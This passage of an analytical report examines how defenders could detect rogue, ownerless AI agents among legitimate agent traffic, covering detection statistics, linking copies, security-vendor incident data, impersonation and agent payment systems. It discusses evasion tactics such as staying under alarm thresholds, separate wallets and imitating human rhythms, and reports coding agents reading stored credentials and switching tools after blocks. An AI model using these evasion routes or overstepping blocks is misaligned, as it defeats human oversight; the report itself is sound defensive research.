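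Their objection applies to the 5% example too. If legitimate agents happen to produce 103 million events, another 5 million takes the total to 108 million and reveals the rogue agents. If every level from 95 to 105 million is equally likely, an alarm set at 105 million catches 5 million rogue events half the time and 1 million a tenth of the time. Rogue agents that want a 90% chance of escaping notice should therefore produce about 1 million events, not 5 million. This is still over 30 times what the square-root law allows, and it grows in proportion to the background.

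Defenders can also reduce their uncertainty. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) points out that a warden can measure his noise accurately during "quiet" periods and then detect Alice when she starts transmitting, even if he didn't know in advance when she would. An online service could similarly compare activity before and after some date. This should work against rogue agents that appear suddenly in steady traffic. It would work poorly against agents that were already active when measurements began, or whose numbers grew gradually along with everyone else's, because the defender would count them as part of the normal level.

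Traffic is also rarely steady. One visit from each iLands agent would have added about 5% to the agent sessions at Clarity's shops on 28 November. If the normal level were known exactly, that excess would be about 38 standard deviations, but during the Thanksgiving surge it would have looked like more holiday shopping.

He and colleagues note that Alice's allies can deliberately transmit interference to keep the warden unsure. Companies that launch and promote new agents have much the same effect on a defender without meaning to.

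### Combining many weak suspicions

Counting events ignores how suspicious each agent looks. A defender who also uses suspicion scores can sometimes detect a group of rogue agents far too small to noticeably change the total.

The idea goes back to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Together, the 11 results are no evidence of a real effect, whereas 40 would have shown that some effects were real, even if nobody could tell which.

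Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned this into a precise method. They consider n scores, nearly all from a bell curve centred on zero, and a small fraction from a bell curve centred higher up. Two numbers describe how hard the problem is:

fraction of unusual scores = n^(−β)

gap between the two centres = √(2r · ln n)

Unusual scores are rarer when β is larger and stand out more when r is larger. Donoho and Jin look at β between 1/2 and 1, where there are fewer unusual scores than the square root of n, too few to show up in a total. No test can detect whether any unusual scores are present if r is below a boundary, which is β − 1/2 when β is at most 3/4 and (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is larger. Above the boundary, their method succeeds even if the defender doesn't know beforehand how many unusual scores there are or how far they stand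 out.

With 100 rogue agents among 1 million, β is 2/3, so r has to exceed 1/6 and the gap has to exceed about 2.1 standard deviations. The required gap rises to about 2.6 among 10 million agents and about 3.0 among 100 million. The test in the earlier example had a gap of 3.6, so it should be able to show that rogue agents are present in all three backgrounds. These boundaries are exact only as n approaches infinity, so they are a rough guide for finite populations.

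In the 1 million case, under the bell curve, about 32 legitimate agents would score more than four standard deviations above the legitimate average. About 35 of the 100 rogue agents would also score that high. The defender would see about 67 agents instead of the expected 32, an excess of six standard deviations in the count, and could be confident that something was wrong. But nearly half of the 67 would be legitimate, and the other 65 rogue agents would be among the million with lower scores. Donoho and Jin likewise distinguish cases where one can only detect that unusual scores exist from easier cases where one can also estimate those scores.

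The method needs independent scores and accurate knowledge of how legitimate agents score, including at the extremes. Donoho and Jin show that it also works for several distributions other than the bell curve, but the defender still has to know which one applies. If twice as many legitimate agents had extreme scores as the bell curve predicts, about 64 would exceed the cutoff with no rogue agents at all, and the defender could not tell that from the 67. The method is powerful when the defender knows how legitimate agents score, but like counting, it can mislead a defender who is wrong about this.

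### What works against masking

Precision depends on the ratio of rogue to legitimate agents, so a larger background lowers it only if the number of rogue agents grows more slowly. With 1,000 rogue agents among 10 million, precision is again 0.9%. Rogue agents may well grow as fast as legitimate ones, because cheaper models and shops that welcome automated customers help both. Axelsson doubted that attacks would grow as fast as logs, but he was writing about break-ins, which don't copy themselves. If rogue agents start copies faster than defenders remove them, their number grows exponentially and could for a while outgrow even a fast-growing background.

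In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe a similar race inside companies. Employees install AI agents without approval, the agents leave behind unapproved scripts and automations, and some of these create more. In their model, the number of unapproved programs grows exponentially once they reproduce faster than the company retires them. Canale and Soulis stress that the model is an argument and doesn't measure anything.

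A rogue population that grows in proportion to the background also becomes easier to detect in the total activity, if the defender knows the normal level. If rogue events make up 0.1% of activity, they equal one standard deviation of the total at 1 million events and ten at 100 million. I therefore expect masking to protect a small, new population better than one that has been growing for a year, though uncertainty about the normal level could extend the protection.

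Growth also gives defenders more data, since they see more examples of legitimate behaviour and see each long-lived agent many times. Suppose a defender facing 10 million legitimate agents acts only on agents that fail the test on two separate occasions. If the test's mistakes are independent, the defender acts on 81 rogue agents and 1,000 legitimate ones, and precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%. Requiring three failures raises precision to 88%, with 73 rogue agents and 10 legitimate ones.

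Repeated checks add little when a legitimate agent fails the test because of an unusual design, since it will keep failing. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems outside human control. One of them, a security engineer, said of years of attempts to flag unusual server or browser behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that". Descriptions of known threats, written by people, had worked better, but someone has to find a first example before anyone can write one.

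### From one copy to the others

Finding one rogue agent is especially useful when the others are copies of it, because any of its traits can serve as a test for the rest. The precision formula applies to this test. The detection rate is the share of the other copies that have the trait, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate agents that have it.

Suppose every rogue copy pays from the same wallet or repeats the same odd phrase, and 1 legitimate agent in a million happens to match. Among 10 million legitimate agents, a search for that trait finds the 100 rogue agents and about 10 others, a precision of 91%. The larger background makes finding the first rogue copy take about ten times as much work, but it does little to protect the others once that copy is found. The search for OpenAI's stray test agents in 2026 is a real example of linking agents to each other.

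Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees suggested looking for habits such as favouring certain domain names, defaulting to one cloud provider or putting misplaced emojis in system health checks. How well this works depends on how rare the habit is. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify an attacker's software more systematically. They built decoy services that an attacking agent can exploit only by doing something revealing.

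One decoy asks the agent to name its model and write a change record before it releases credentials. Models word such records differently, so a classifier compares the text with samples from known models. Other decoys probe the harness. If a harness hides passwords from its model, for example, the agent will later try to log in with the masked version. Other clues to the harness are how long it lets a command run and whether it makes several calls at once.

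Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time and the right harness from four candidates 92% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped identify the model.

This narrows the search but doesn't finish it. The original test flagged 90 rogue agents and 100,000 legitimate ones among 10 million. If the 15 models were equally popular, keeping only agents that seemed to run the captured copy's model would leave about 81 rogue agents and 6,700 legitimate ones. Filtering the same way by harness, with four equally popular ones, would leave about 75 rogue agents and 1,700 legitimate ones. Roughly 4% of the remaining agents would then be rogue, nearly 50 times the original 0.09%. This assumes that the clues are independent of the original test and that every flagged agent encounters a decoy. The gain would also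 be smaller if the rogue agents used a popular model.

Legitimate agents share models and tools too, which is the main weakness of linking. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguished six agent systems, human visitors and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy in a small test, using network traces, timing and behaviour on the page. Three of the six ran the same model, so the differences between them came from the software around it. That software is open source, and a trait that identifies a rogue agent built with it also matches every legitimate agent built with it.

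*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports a similar result with seven browsing agents and 56 students. Technical details revealed by the browser were of limited use when several agents shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from people and from one another. Some agents pasted text where others typed it, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse. Wang and colleagues detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. But their method identified products, so agents run by two customers of the same product would look alike even if one had gone rogue.

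Linking therefore works best on traits that come from the copies' shared history, such as a wallet, a key or a peculiar instruction, and worst on traits that come from software anyone can download. A careful population could remove many of the useful traits. Each copy could keep its own wallet, one of the arrangements Qu and colleagues describe, and copies that can rewrite their own code could make themselves behave differently from one another. This takes effort and money, though, and one forgotten trait may be enough to connect them.

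### When the background changes its behaviour

Besides becoming more numerous, legitimate agents may start to behave more like rogue ones, which would raise the false-alarm rate, f. The number of false alarms is N·f, where N is the number of legitimate agents. With 1 million agents, raising f from 1% to 10% produces 100,000 false alarms, the same as keeping f at 1% and growing to 10 million agents. If both happen, there are 1 million false alarms.

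In the bell-curve example, a defender can adapt less well to a fairly modest change in legitimate agents' behaviour than to tenfold growth in their number. Holding false alarms at 10,000 while the background grew tenfold lowered the number of rogue agents caught from 90 to 70. Suppose instead that the background stays at 1 million, but the average legitimate agent's score moves one standard deviation towards the rogue average. At the old cutoff, the false-alarm rate jumps from 1% to about 9%. If the defender raises the cutoff to get back to 10,000 false alarms, the test catches only about 61 rogue agents.

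Bollinger and colleagues describe a signal that has lost value as legitimate use has grown. An agent that relies on a company's model has to contact that company's servers at every reasoning step, and their interviewees considered monitoring this traffic the most reliable detection method available. But so many legitimate developers now send such traffic that its volume alone reveals little, and only unusual scale or timing stands out.

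In the extreme case, a legitimate program does exactly what the defender is looking for. Canale and Soulis, who were trying to find AI agents on company computers, call such a program a "behavioural twin". An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, and so do ordinary software installers and programming tools. On a test bench with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also checked which remote service a program was connected to, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs, although the bench was small and ran on one computer.

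Some legitimate agents could behave just like rogue ones. A customer's agent that rents a server, starts a helper on it and pays in cryptocurrency takes the same steps as a rogue agent copying itself. Suppose 1% of 10 million legitimate agents do this. A test based on those steps can't distinguish these 100,000 agents from the 100 rogue agents, so its precision can't exceed 0.1%, even with a stricter cutoff, repeated tests or more data. To do better, the defender needs information that the behaviour doesn't reveal, such as who owns the agent.

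## Do legitimate agents behave like rogue ones?

Some legitimate agents already behave like rogue ones. On company computers, coding agents set off security rules meant for intruders. On websites, shopping agents sign in, fill in forms and present themselves as ordinary human visitors. Security firms collected almost all of this evidence from their own customers, so it is better evidence of where the two kinds of behaviour overlap than of how often they do.

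### On company computers

Sophos makes security software that checks what programs do on customers' Windows computers against a list of rules. Some rules block an action, and others silently record it. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026. It counts the computers on which coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, or programs they had started, triggered a rule, and groups the rules by what an attacker would be trying to achieve.

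Of the blocking-rule hits, 56.2% concerned attempts to reach stored passwords and similar secrets (credential access), and 28.8% concerned attempts to run code in suspicious ways (execution). Another 4.1% came from a protective mode that stopped agents from running little-known programs, none of which looked malicious. Hits on the silent rules most often concerned evading defences (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%), the traffic an intruder uses to steer a hacked machine. Agents set off these rules by making network calls, starting other programs and writing commands as attackers also do.

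One rule, which detects programs that decrypt a browser's saved data, produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits. In Sophos's example, the rule was triggered by GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents, whose browsing skill decrypts that data while automating a browser session. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but still thinks blocking it was right.

Other cases are harder to judge. On one computer, Claude closed the user's browser, ran a script to read the credentials stored in it, and then listed the credentials saved in Windows. The user had started Claude with permission requests turned off. On another computer, Cursor tried to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup, a common way for malware to survive a restart. Sophos could not tell what the script was for.

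Codex behaved most like an intruder. It was trying to download Python from the official website, and it began with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse to fetch files. Sophos's software blocked it. Codex tried again one second later, saving to a different place, and tried several more variations ten minutes after that. When those failed too, it switched within seconds to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that attackers misuse, which the software also blocked. Changing methods after a failure used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but Sophos observes that harmless agents now do it routinely.

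More than five years ago, Sophos began blocking a style of formatting that attackers used to disguise commands. AI agents now produce similar formatting, so Sophos had to loosen the rule. The change reduced false alarms, but it presumably also lets through some attackers who disguise commands this way.

Sophos says the shift is "not large yet" but considers the trend clear, and describes the data as a first pass over a short period. The percentages are shares of alarms, so they don't show what proportion of agents set off an alarm, and a defender would need that proportion to calculate a false-alarm rate. Sophos doesn't publish the number of computers, but the three blocking shares are exactly what 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 would give, and the shares of the four credential rules match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. Both matches would be unlikely in a large sample, so the study may cover only about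 a hundred computers.

Software like this would monitor an ownerless agent only if the agent broke into a company's computers or escaped from a process already running there. It would not be running on a server the agent rented. On a developer's laptop, an escaped copy would run alongside programs that routinely read credentials and work around blocks.

### On websites

Most of what legitimate agents do on websites is harmless. Cequence, another security firm, sorted 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85% of them only read pages or compared products, and about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. Rijo reports that 85% of agent requests in HUMAN Security's October data were likewise for product and search pages.

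In Microsoft Clarity's first study, 25.21% of agent sessions reached a checkout, against 14.65% of human ones, but the agent figure may be too high. Rijo calculated that the published percentages fit a base of about 1.2 million sessions, not the 5.2 million Clarity announced. If none of the other 4 million reached a checkout, the true agent share would be about 6%. Few agents that reach a checkout seem to buy anything. At the 979 shops Clarity followed in late November, about 0.2% of agent sessions included a purchase.

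The minority of visits that go beyond reading matter most here, because an ownerless agent that has to earn and spend money would do the same things. It would submit forms, and it would connect from a rented server, whereas most shoppers connect from homes and phones. Both traits used to be suspicious, but Muse now shares them. It runs in the cloud, and Pogorelec reports that in DataDome's sample it sent about eight times as many requests to forms as to login pages.

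Some legitimate agents also pass for people. Pogorelec describes a Cequence case in which a new stream of automated traffic reached a large telecoms company the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put phones and other devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Pogorelec doesn't name the agent, but the timing fits Muse. Lagonsin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic*, reports that Cequence found Muse at more than half of the customers it studied and that Muse also posed as an ordinary browser.

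The company's existing tools scored more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious, and the company let the traffic continue under monitoring. That was a reasonable way to treat paying customers, but the company would probably also have let an ownerless agent continue if it had behaved the same way.

Many sites don't check visiting agents at all. In June 2026 DataDome sent ten test bots to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited websites. Rijo reports that 65.3% let all ten through without a block or a challenge, and 2.4% stopped all ten. The test covered only homepages, and a shop that lets any program read its homepage may still guard its login page. Even so, resembling a legitimate agent would matter only at the sites that stopped at least one bot, which were about a third of the total.

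### Borrowed names

An agent can also look legitimate by using a known agent's name, which is only a line of text that any program can send. For one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. According to Pogorelec, the visitors were testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. They made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week, so about three in five "agent" visits in the combined counts were fake.

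Other firms have also found impostors, though their counts leave out any that went undetected. In early 2026 DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta-ExternalAgent, one of Meta's crawlers, and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when ChatGPT's users ask questions. Nearly 2.4% of the requests made in the name of Perplexity's crawler were fraudulent, the highest rate for any agent. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor that posed as 32 AI bots while searching for credentials.

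The security firm Radware found bots posing as the agent modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*, sites used to assume that good bots "only read, never write", so they could refuse any bot that tried to submit data. Agents that book hotels and buy tickets have to submit data, so sites that want their business must now allow it. Radware also found that AI companies verify their agents in different ways, which lets an attacker imitate whichever agent is easiest to fake.

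A false name would help an ownerless agent only at sites that admit agents by name without further checks. Radware recommends checking whether an agent's internet address matches the operator it claims, and a signature would be a stronger check. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Muse began signing some of its requests around 12 October, though few carried a signature by the end of the month. For now, an ownerless agent has little reason to risk giving a false name. Almost none of the legitimate agent sessions in the Arkose data that Lagonsin reported disclosed a verified identity, so an agent that gives no name is in the large majority.

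### Telling agents from people

Some security firms are more confident. HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Detection* (2026) argues that updated versions of familiar techniques can still detect AI agents. HUMAN's researchers ran sessions through various AI services, looked for telltale signs and combined five kinds of signal:

| Signal | Human visitors | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Varied home and mobile connections | Cloud or hosted machines, or reused patterns |
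| Browser | Behaves like the version it claims to be | Small inconsistencies with that version |
| Environment | No automation tools | Injected scripts, helper programs or no visible window |
| Interaction | Imprecise and varied | Precise and repetitive |
| Session over time | Changes gradually | Stays fixed or changes mechanically |

Every agent that HUMAN analysed relied on at least one of three well-known browser automation tools: Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer. Individual products also left their own marks. Genspark's agent added an element with its own name to every page it opened, and Manus's browser contained a helper extension that a site could test for. ChatGPT's agent moved the mouse in straight lines between targets, to coordinates in multiples of a quarter of a pixel, while a person doing the same task moved it along a wandering path.

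The findings date from February, before Muse, and they depend on knowing the products in advance. The larger limitation is that every row of the table compares agents with people. A site could tell that a rogue agent using Playwright was an agent, which was enough when few honest visitors were agents, but it could not tell whether anyone had sent the agent.

Behaviour over a whole session or fleet can provide more evidence. At one consumer brand, behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and conventional bot scores would have missed about 82% of them, according to Pogorelec. A browser update exposed the disguised agent at the telecoms company. The company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, whereas the share of the agent's traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. Only an operator updating a fleet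 of browsers together would produce such a jump.

### Decoys and agents that adapt

Another way to find rogue agents is to set up a honeypot, a decoy system that no legitimate user has a reason to visit, so almost any activity on it deserves attention. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend honeypots designed to attract AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, and want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on these agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* and work by Pasquini and colleagues show that a honeypot can provoke an attacker into revealing that it is an AI model, and sometimes which one.

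Honeypots catch agents that break in, but an ownerless agent that sold articles and paid its bills would never need to touch one. To attract that kind of agent, a decoy would have to offer something it needs, such as paid work or cheap servers with no identity check, but legitimate agents and people would respond to the same offer. Even a decoy inside a company network might catch innocent agents, since Codex's search for a working download tool suggests that coding agents will try whatever they can access.

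Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect detection to become harder, partly because agents can vary their behaviour, which quickly makes any description of an attack out of date. In 2025 Google documented PROMPTFLUX, malware that prompted Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code. An attacking agent could also act too rarely to trigger an alarm, or use the same tools as the agents that companies deploy to run their own computers.

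The second reason is that an attack can be spread across several models and companies, so that none of them sees enough to recognise it. In one experiment they cite, splitting malicious coding tasks between two models, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus, raised the success rate to 43%, from 3% with either model alone. By contrast, Anthropic could see the wider campaign in September 2025, when a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The third reason is that agents could launch many sophisticated attacks at once and overwhelm the people who investigate them.

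These are largely predictions, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that almost nothing is known about how such agents behave. The first two would apply equally to an ownerless population trying to hide, since it could also rewrite its software and buy access from several model companies. The third applies less, because a population that supports itself with small jobs doesn't need to strike many targets at once.

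They also see an advantage for defenders. Layers of defence force an attacker to make repeated attempts, and each attempt is another chance to notice the attacker. If a defender has a 10% chance of noticing each attempt, and the chances are independent, the defender has a 65% chance of noticing at least one of ten attempts. If the chance per attempt is 20%, this rises to 89%. But Codex also made repeated attempts, so a defender who counts failures will flag persistent legitimate agents as well.

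### What might mark an agent without an owner

Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six questions that detection should answer. The last is who is responsible for an agent and under whose authority it acts, and an agent's behaviour gives only indirect clues to that. Nobody has published measurements of a population of ownerless agents, so applying any of the clues below to one is conjecture, even where the behaviour of legitimate agents is well documented.

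The most promising difference is daily rhythm. Pogorelec reports that Muse's traffic rises and falls in a way that fits its users' activity rather than a scheduled crawl. DataDome also found "clear daily usage cycles" in Model Context Protocol traffic, according to 01net's *DataDome Report*. An agent with no user to wait for might work as much at 4 a.m. as at noon.

Suppose agents with users start 10% of their tasks during the eight quietest hours of the night, while an ownerless agent works evenly around the clock, starting a third of its tasks then. A site that flags any agent with at least six night-time tasks out of 20 would catch about 70% of the ownerless agents and wrongly flag about 1% of the legitimate ones. But if one legitimate agent in 20 also worked around the clock, monitoring prices or running scheduled jobs, the false-alarm rate would rise to about 4.6%.

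The test has other weaknesses. The site must know the user's time zone and be able to tell that the 20 tasks came from the same agent. An ownerless agent that works for human customers would pick up some of their daily rhythm, since it would reply when they write. It could also stop working at night. If it pays for its model by use, it would lose working time but save money, so the disguise might cost little.

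A second possible clue is that no person ever takes over from the agent. Clarity has trouble separating agents' actions from their users', which suggests that people do take over, especially to pay. An account that an agent uses for months without a person stepping in would be unusual today. It will become less unusual as people trust their agents with payment cards, and the account of a person who uses a shop only through an agent would look the same as a rogue agent's.

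Sites could test for a person more directly. Cequence advises saving extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to account control. A legitimate agent can ask its user to approve a payment or enter a code, but an ownerless agent has no user to ask. Such checks need not shut out legitimate agents, since the agent at the telecoms company got through multi-factor authentication. But passing them doesn't prove that an agent has a user, because an ownerless agent could read a code sent to its own email account or pay a stranger to pass a harder check.

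Simultaneous updates are the best documented of the three clues, but they point to a shared operator, and most fleets of agents have a legitimate one. A defender who had already found one rogue copy could look for others that changed version at the same moment. Rogue agents with no owner might instead stand out by never updating, if nobody maintained their software. However, a capable agent could update itself, and one that rented its browser from a hosting company would get new versions automatically.

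## What do compute sellers and payment networks see when the customer is an agent?

An ownerless agent can read most websites without identifying itself, but companies that sell servers and model access can require more information from their customers. How much they learn depends mainly on how the customer pays. A card usually leads to a person whose identity a bank has checked, while some services that accept cryptocurrency ask for no identification.

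### What the sellers observe

A company that rents out servers typically sees the customer's email address, billing name, payment method and login IP addresses, along with the amount and destination of the machine's traffic. It doesn't normally look inside the machine.

From outside the server, an AI agent looks unremarkable. Akamai, which rents out servers, publishes a guide to moving a personal agent called OpenClaw from a laptop to a server that runs continuously. OpenClaw is an open-source program that takes instructions through chat apps. The model company does the heavy computing on its own machines, so the rented server needs no graphics chips. Akamai would see one small machine exchanging traffic with a model company day and night, and an ownerless copy of OpenClaw would look the same. The guide restricts remote logins to the owner's internet address, so an owner might leave a trace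 by occasionally logging in from home. But many ordinary servers run for months without a login, so a lack of logins wouldn't by itself show that an agent has no owner.

A model company sees far more, because the text of every request passes through its systems. It could read an agent's standing instructions and its plans for finding money. It also tends to require more of its customers. The crypto publication Bankless complains that most AI platforms require identity checks, their own billing and manual top-ups, so an agent that runs out of credit overnight stops until a human adds more. Manual top-ups are inconvenient for owners but useful to defenders, because each one is evidence that somebody is still looking after the agent.

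An agent can avoid this scrutiny by buying model access through a reseller, in which case the model company sees the reseller's account. It can also avoid it by running a freely downloadable model on its own server, but that requires a more expensive machine and makes it harder to break even.

People now set up agents to buy tiny amounts around the clock, unattended, which might once have seemed odd in a customer. Developers put an allowance in an agent's wallet, and the agent buys data, computing power or help from a stronger model without asking anyone to approve each purchase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis on how soon new wallets start spending. In late 2025 the median new wallet waited 73 days after its first deposit before it paid for anything. By the third quarter of 2026 the median wait was 18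 minutes, and about two-thirds of new wallets spent money within an hour. A rogue agent's newly funded copy would also start spending soon after its first deposit.

### A machine payment, step by step

Chainalysis was measuring x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced in May 2025. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web reserved but, as the IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026) notes, never standardised for common use. *x402 Specification v2* gives an example in which a program buys market data for one cent:

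1. The agent asks a server for the data.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the currency, the blockchain to use, the wallet address to pay and a time limit of 60 seconds.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation. It contains the paying and receiving addresses, the amount, the period in which it is valid, and a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice.
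4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server, or a go-between called a facilitator, checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount and the time. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee, and the server returns the data with a receipt.

The seller learns the customer's wallet address and whatever any web request reveals, such as an internet address. Cloudflare's *x402* describes customers paying "without accounts, sessions, or API keys". The specification allows sellers to add a sign-in, but signing in with a wallet proves only that the customer controls that wallet.

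The public blockchain record is no more informative. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that an x402 payment looks exactly like any other authorised transfer of the same type in USDC, the dollar-linked token that nearly all x402 payments use. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), of the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, writes that a simple script and an AI agent leave identical records. Agents' owners can declare themselves in public registries, but most don't, and nobody verifies the claims of those who do. Bank-style controls also fit these payments badly, because the payments are smaller than nearly every value threshold and more frequent than nearly every frequency threshold allows.

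### How much of this trade is real?

Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total, an average of about 26 cents each. Chainalysis found more than 138 million on one of the three, Base, and over 87% of those were for less than 10 cents.

Most of this trade is not what it seems. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. It traced where the money went because the usual signs of fake trading are identical, automated payments at all hours, and real agents make those too.

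Ling and colleagues classed 21.2% of 136.7 million x402 payments as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in a November 2025 campaign, then stopped within two seconds of one another. Another 63.8% of payments passed between wallets that the researchers could link, usually because the same source had funded them. Only 15% reached somebody outside a linked group. Trading with yourself is cheap on x402 because facilitators cover the transaction fees, which the researchers estimate at about $355,583 for all the payments.

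They could not rule out that up to $20.3 million was genuine trade, but could trace only $187,861 from outside buyers to services listed in the main public catalogue. Hodge, using different filters, kept $25.6 million as likely commerce and judged that 0.6% to 7.5% of it, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, came from agents. His tests may undercount agents because they classify an agent as a script if it keeps paying one service the same price.

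Other totals vary for similar reasons. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security firm, cites the investment firm Keyrock's figure of $73 million for payments by AI agents up to April 2026, while Visa gives an adjusted figure of $15 million for x402. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares figures of $24 million and about $3 million for the same 30 days. The head of research at Chainalysis expects exponential growth, but the company's total for the third quarter is barely higher than the one Ling and colleagues reached in June. Either trade on Base hardly grew over the summer or the two counts use different rules.

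The fake trade also gives rogue agents cover. Suppose all the iLands agents left their platform and paid their running costs, about $6,200 a day, through x402. Their monthly spending would be 17 to 37 times the $5,000 to $11,000 that Hodge attributes to agents, so it would be obvious to anyone who could isolate genuine agent spending. But it would add only 4% to Ling and colleagues' total, which averages about $158,000 a day.

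Payments on a public blockchain stay visible permanently, which is a weakness for an agent trying to hide. Ling and colleagues linked 337 wallets to a single operator partly because one source had given each of them exactly $50 or $40. A rogue agent that funded its copies from its own wallet would leave the same pattern, and a defender who had found one copy could follow the money to the others. But companies that manage wallets for their customers' agents also fund those wallets from one account, so the pattern alone can't identify a rogue population.

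A self-supporting agent might also stand out because it both earns and spends. In the x402 network, almost all money moves one way, from paying wallets to a few receiving ones, and it rarely passes through a chain of businesses, so a wallet that sold articles to strangers and spent the proceeds on servers would be unusual. The agent could use separate wallets for income and spending, but any direct transfer between them would be public.

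### Agents that pay for their own hosting

In February 2026 Alby, a bitcoin wallet maker, published the best-documented case of an agent buying its own infrastructure. *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, the notes to a podcast interview with the Alby developer Roland Bewick, describes an OpenClaw agent that rented a server, started a "child" agent on it, gave the child money and bought it credits for an AI model. The agent paid over Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments. The notes recommend buying from LNVPS, which rents servers without identity checks, and PayPerQ, which sells access to models without requiring an account.

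A person did much of the groundwork. Bewick built the project and the tools, and the parent agent was already running. Alby's *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw* describes the normal set-up, in which the user starts a wallet, creates a connection to it and passes the secret link to the agent. The user can also set a monthly budget. In Alby's example of buying a service, the agent pays only after the user confirms. Bewick's agent evidently had more freedom than that, but only to spend money. The interview notes mention no income, so the project demonstrated copying but not the self-funding that a population of agents would need to continue after its backer lost interest.

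In *From wallet to company*, EigenCloud writes that Sovra, an AI cartoonist it built, increases its own funds and reinvests its revenue "without human intervention". EigenCloud sells infrastructure for such agents and gives no figures for Sovra's income or costs. Sovra runs in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading what is inside. A company that hosted a rogue agent in an enclave could not inspect it.

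Both agents had owners, but the services they used would work equally well for an agent without one. Those services also have ordinary customers. Bewick argues that people should not tie everything their agents do to their own names, and that agents need sellers without identity checks because they can't upload a passport. BitLaunch advertises servers specifically for OpenClaw and takes Bitcoin, Litecoin and Ethereum, though it requires an account. A seller like this can't treat an agent as suspicious for being anonymous, because it advertises to anonymous agents.

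### Payments that require an owner

The card companies and Google have gone the other way and built systems that connect each purchase to somebody.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are statements that the user signs with a cryptographic key. If the user is present, the agent fills a shopping cart and the user signs a mandate for those items at that price. If the user will be away, they sign a mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200. Another mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was there.

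The merchant gets proof that the holder of a key approved the purchase, or approved limits that cover it. Someone still has to vouch that the key belongs to a person, which the issuing bank can do for card payments. AP2 also supports cryptocurrency payments, where an ownerless agent could in principle hold the "user's" key and sign its own mandates, unless the merchant accepted only keys that a trusted firm had vouched for.

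Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, lets a merchant identify an agent's operator and confirm that Visa has approved it. Visa lists the operator's public key, and the agent signs its requests to merchants with the matching private key. Each signature is specific to the merchant and page, expires quickly and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent may attach details about the customer, but the signature alone doesn't prove that a customer wanted the purchase.

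Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in April 2025. It registers agents and gives each one a stand-in card number, called an agentic token, that works only for that agent and within the limits the cardholder has accepted. The merchant receives a payment that a registered agent made on a real card, and the bank can cancel the token without replacing the card.

| Route | What the seller can check | Who has checked a person or company | What an ownerless agent would need |
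|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary card | The card is valid | The bank | Someone's card |
| AP2 with a card | The user's key approved the purchase or its limits | The bank | Someone's card and signing key |
| Visa's protocol | An approved operator sent the request | Visa (the operator) and the bank (the cardholder) | An account with an approved operator, and someone's card |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The token belongs to this agent and card | Mastercard (the agent) and the bank (the cardholder) | A registered agent and someone's card |
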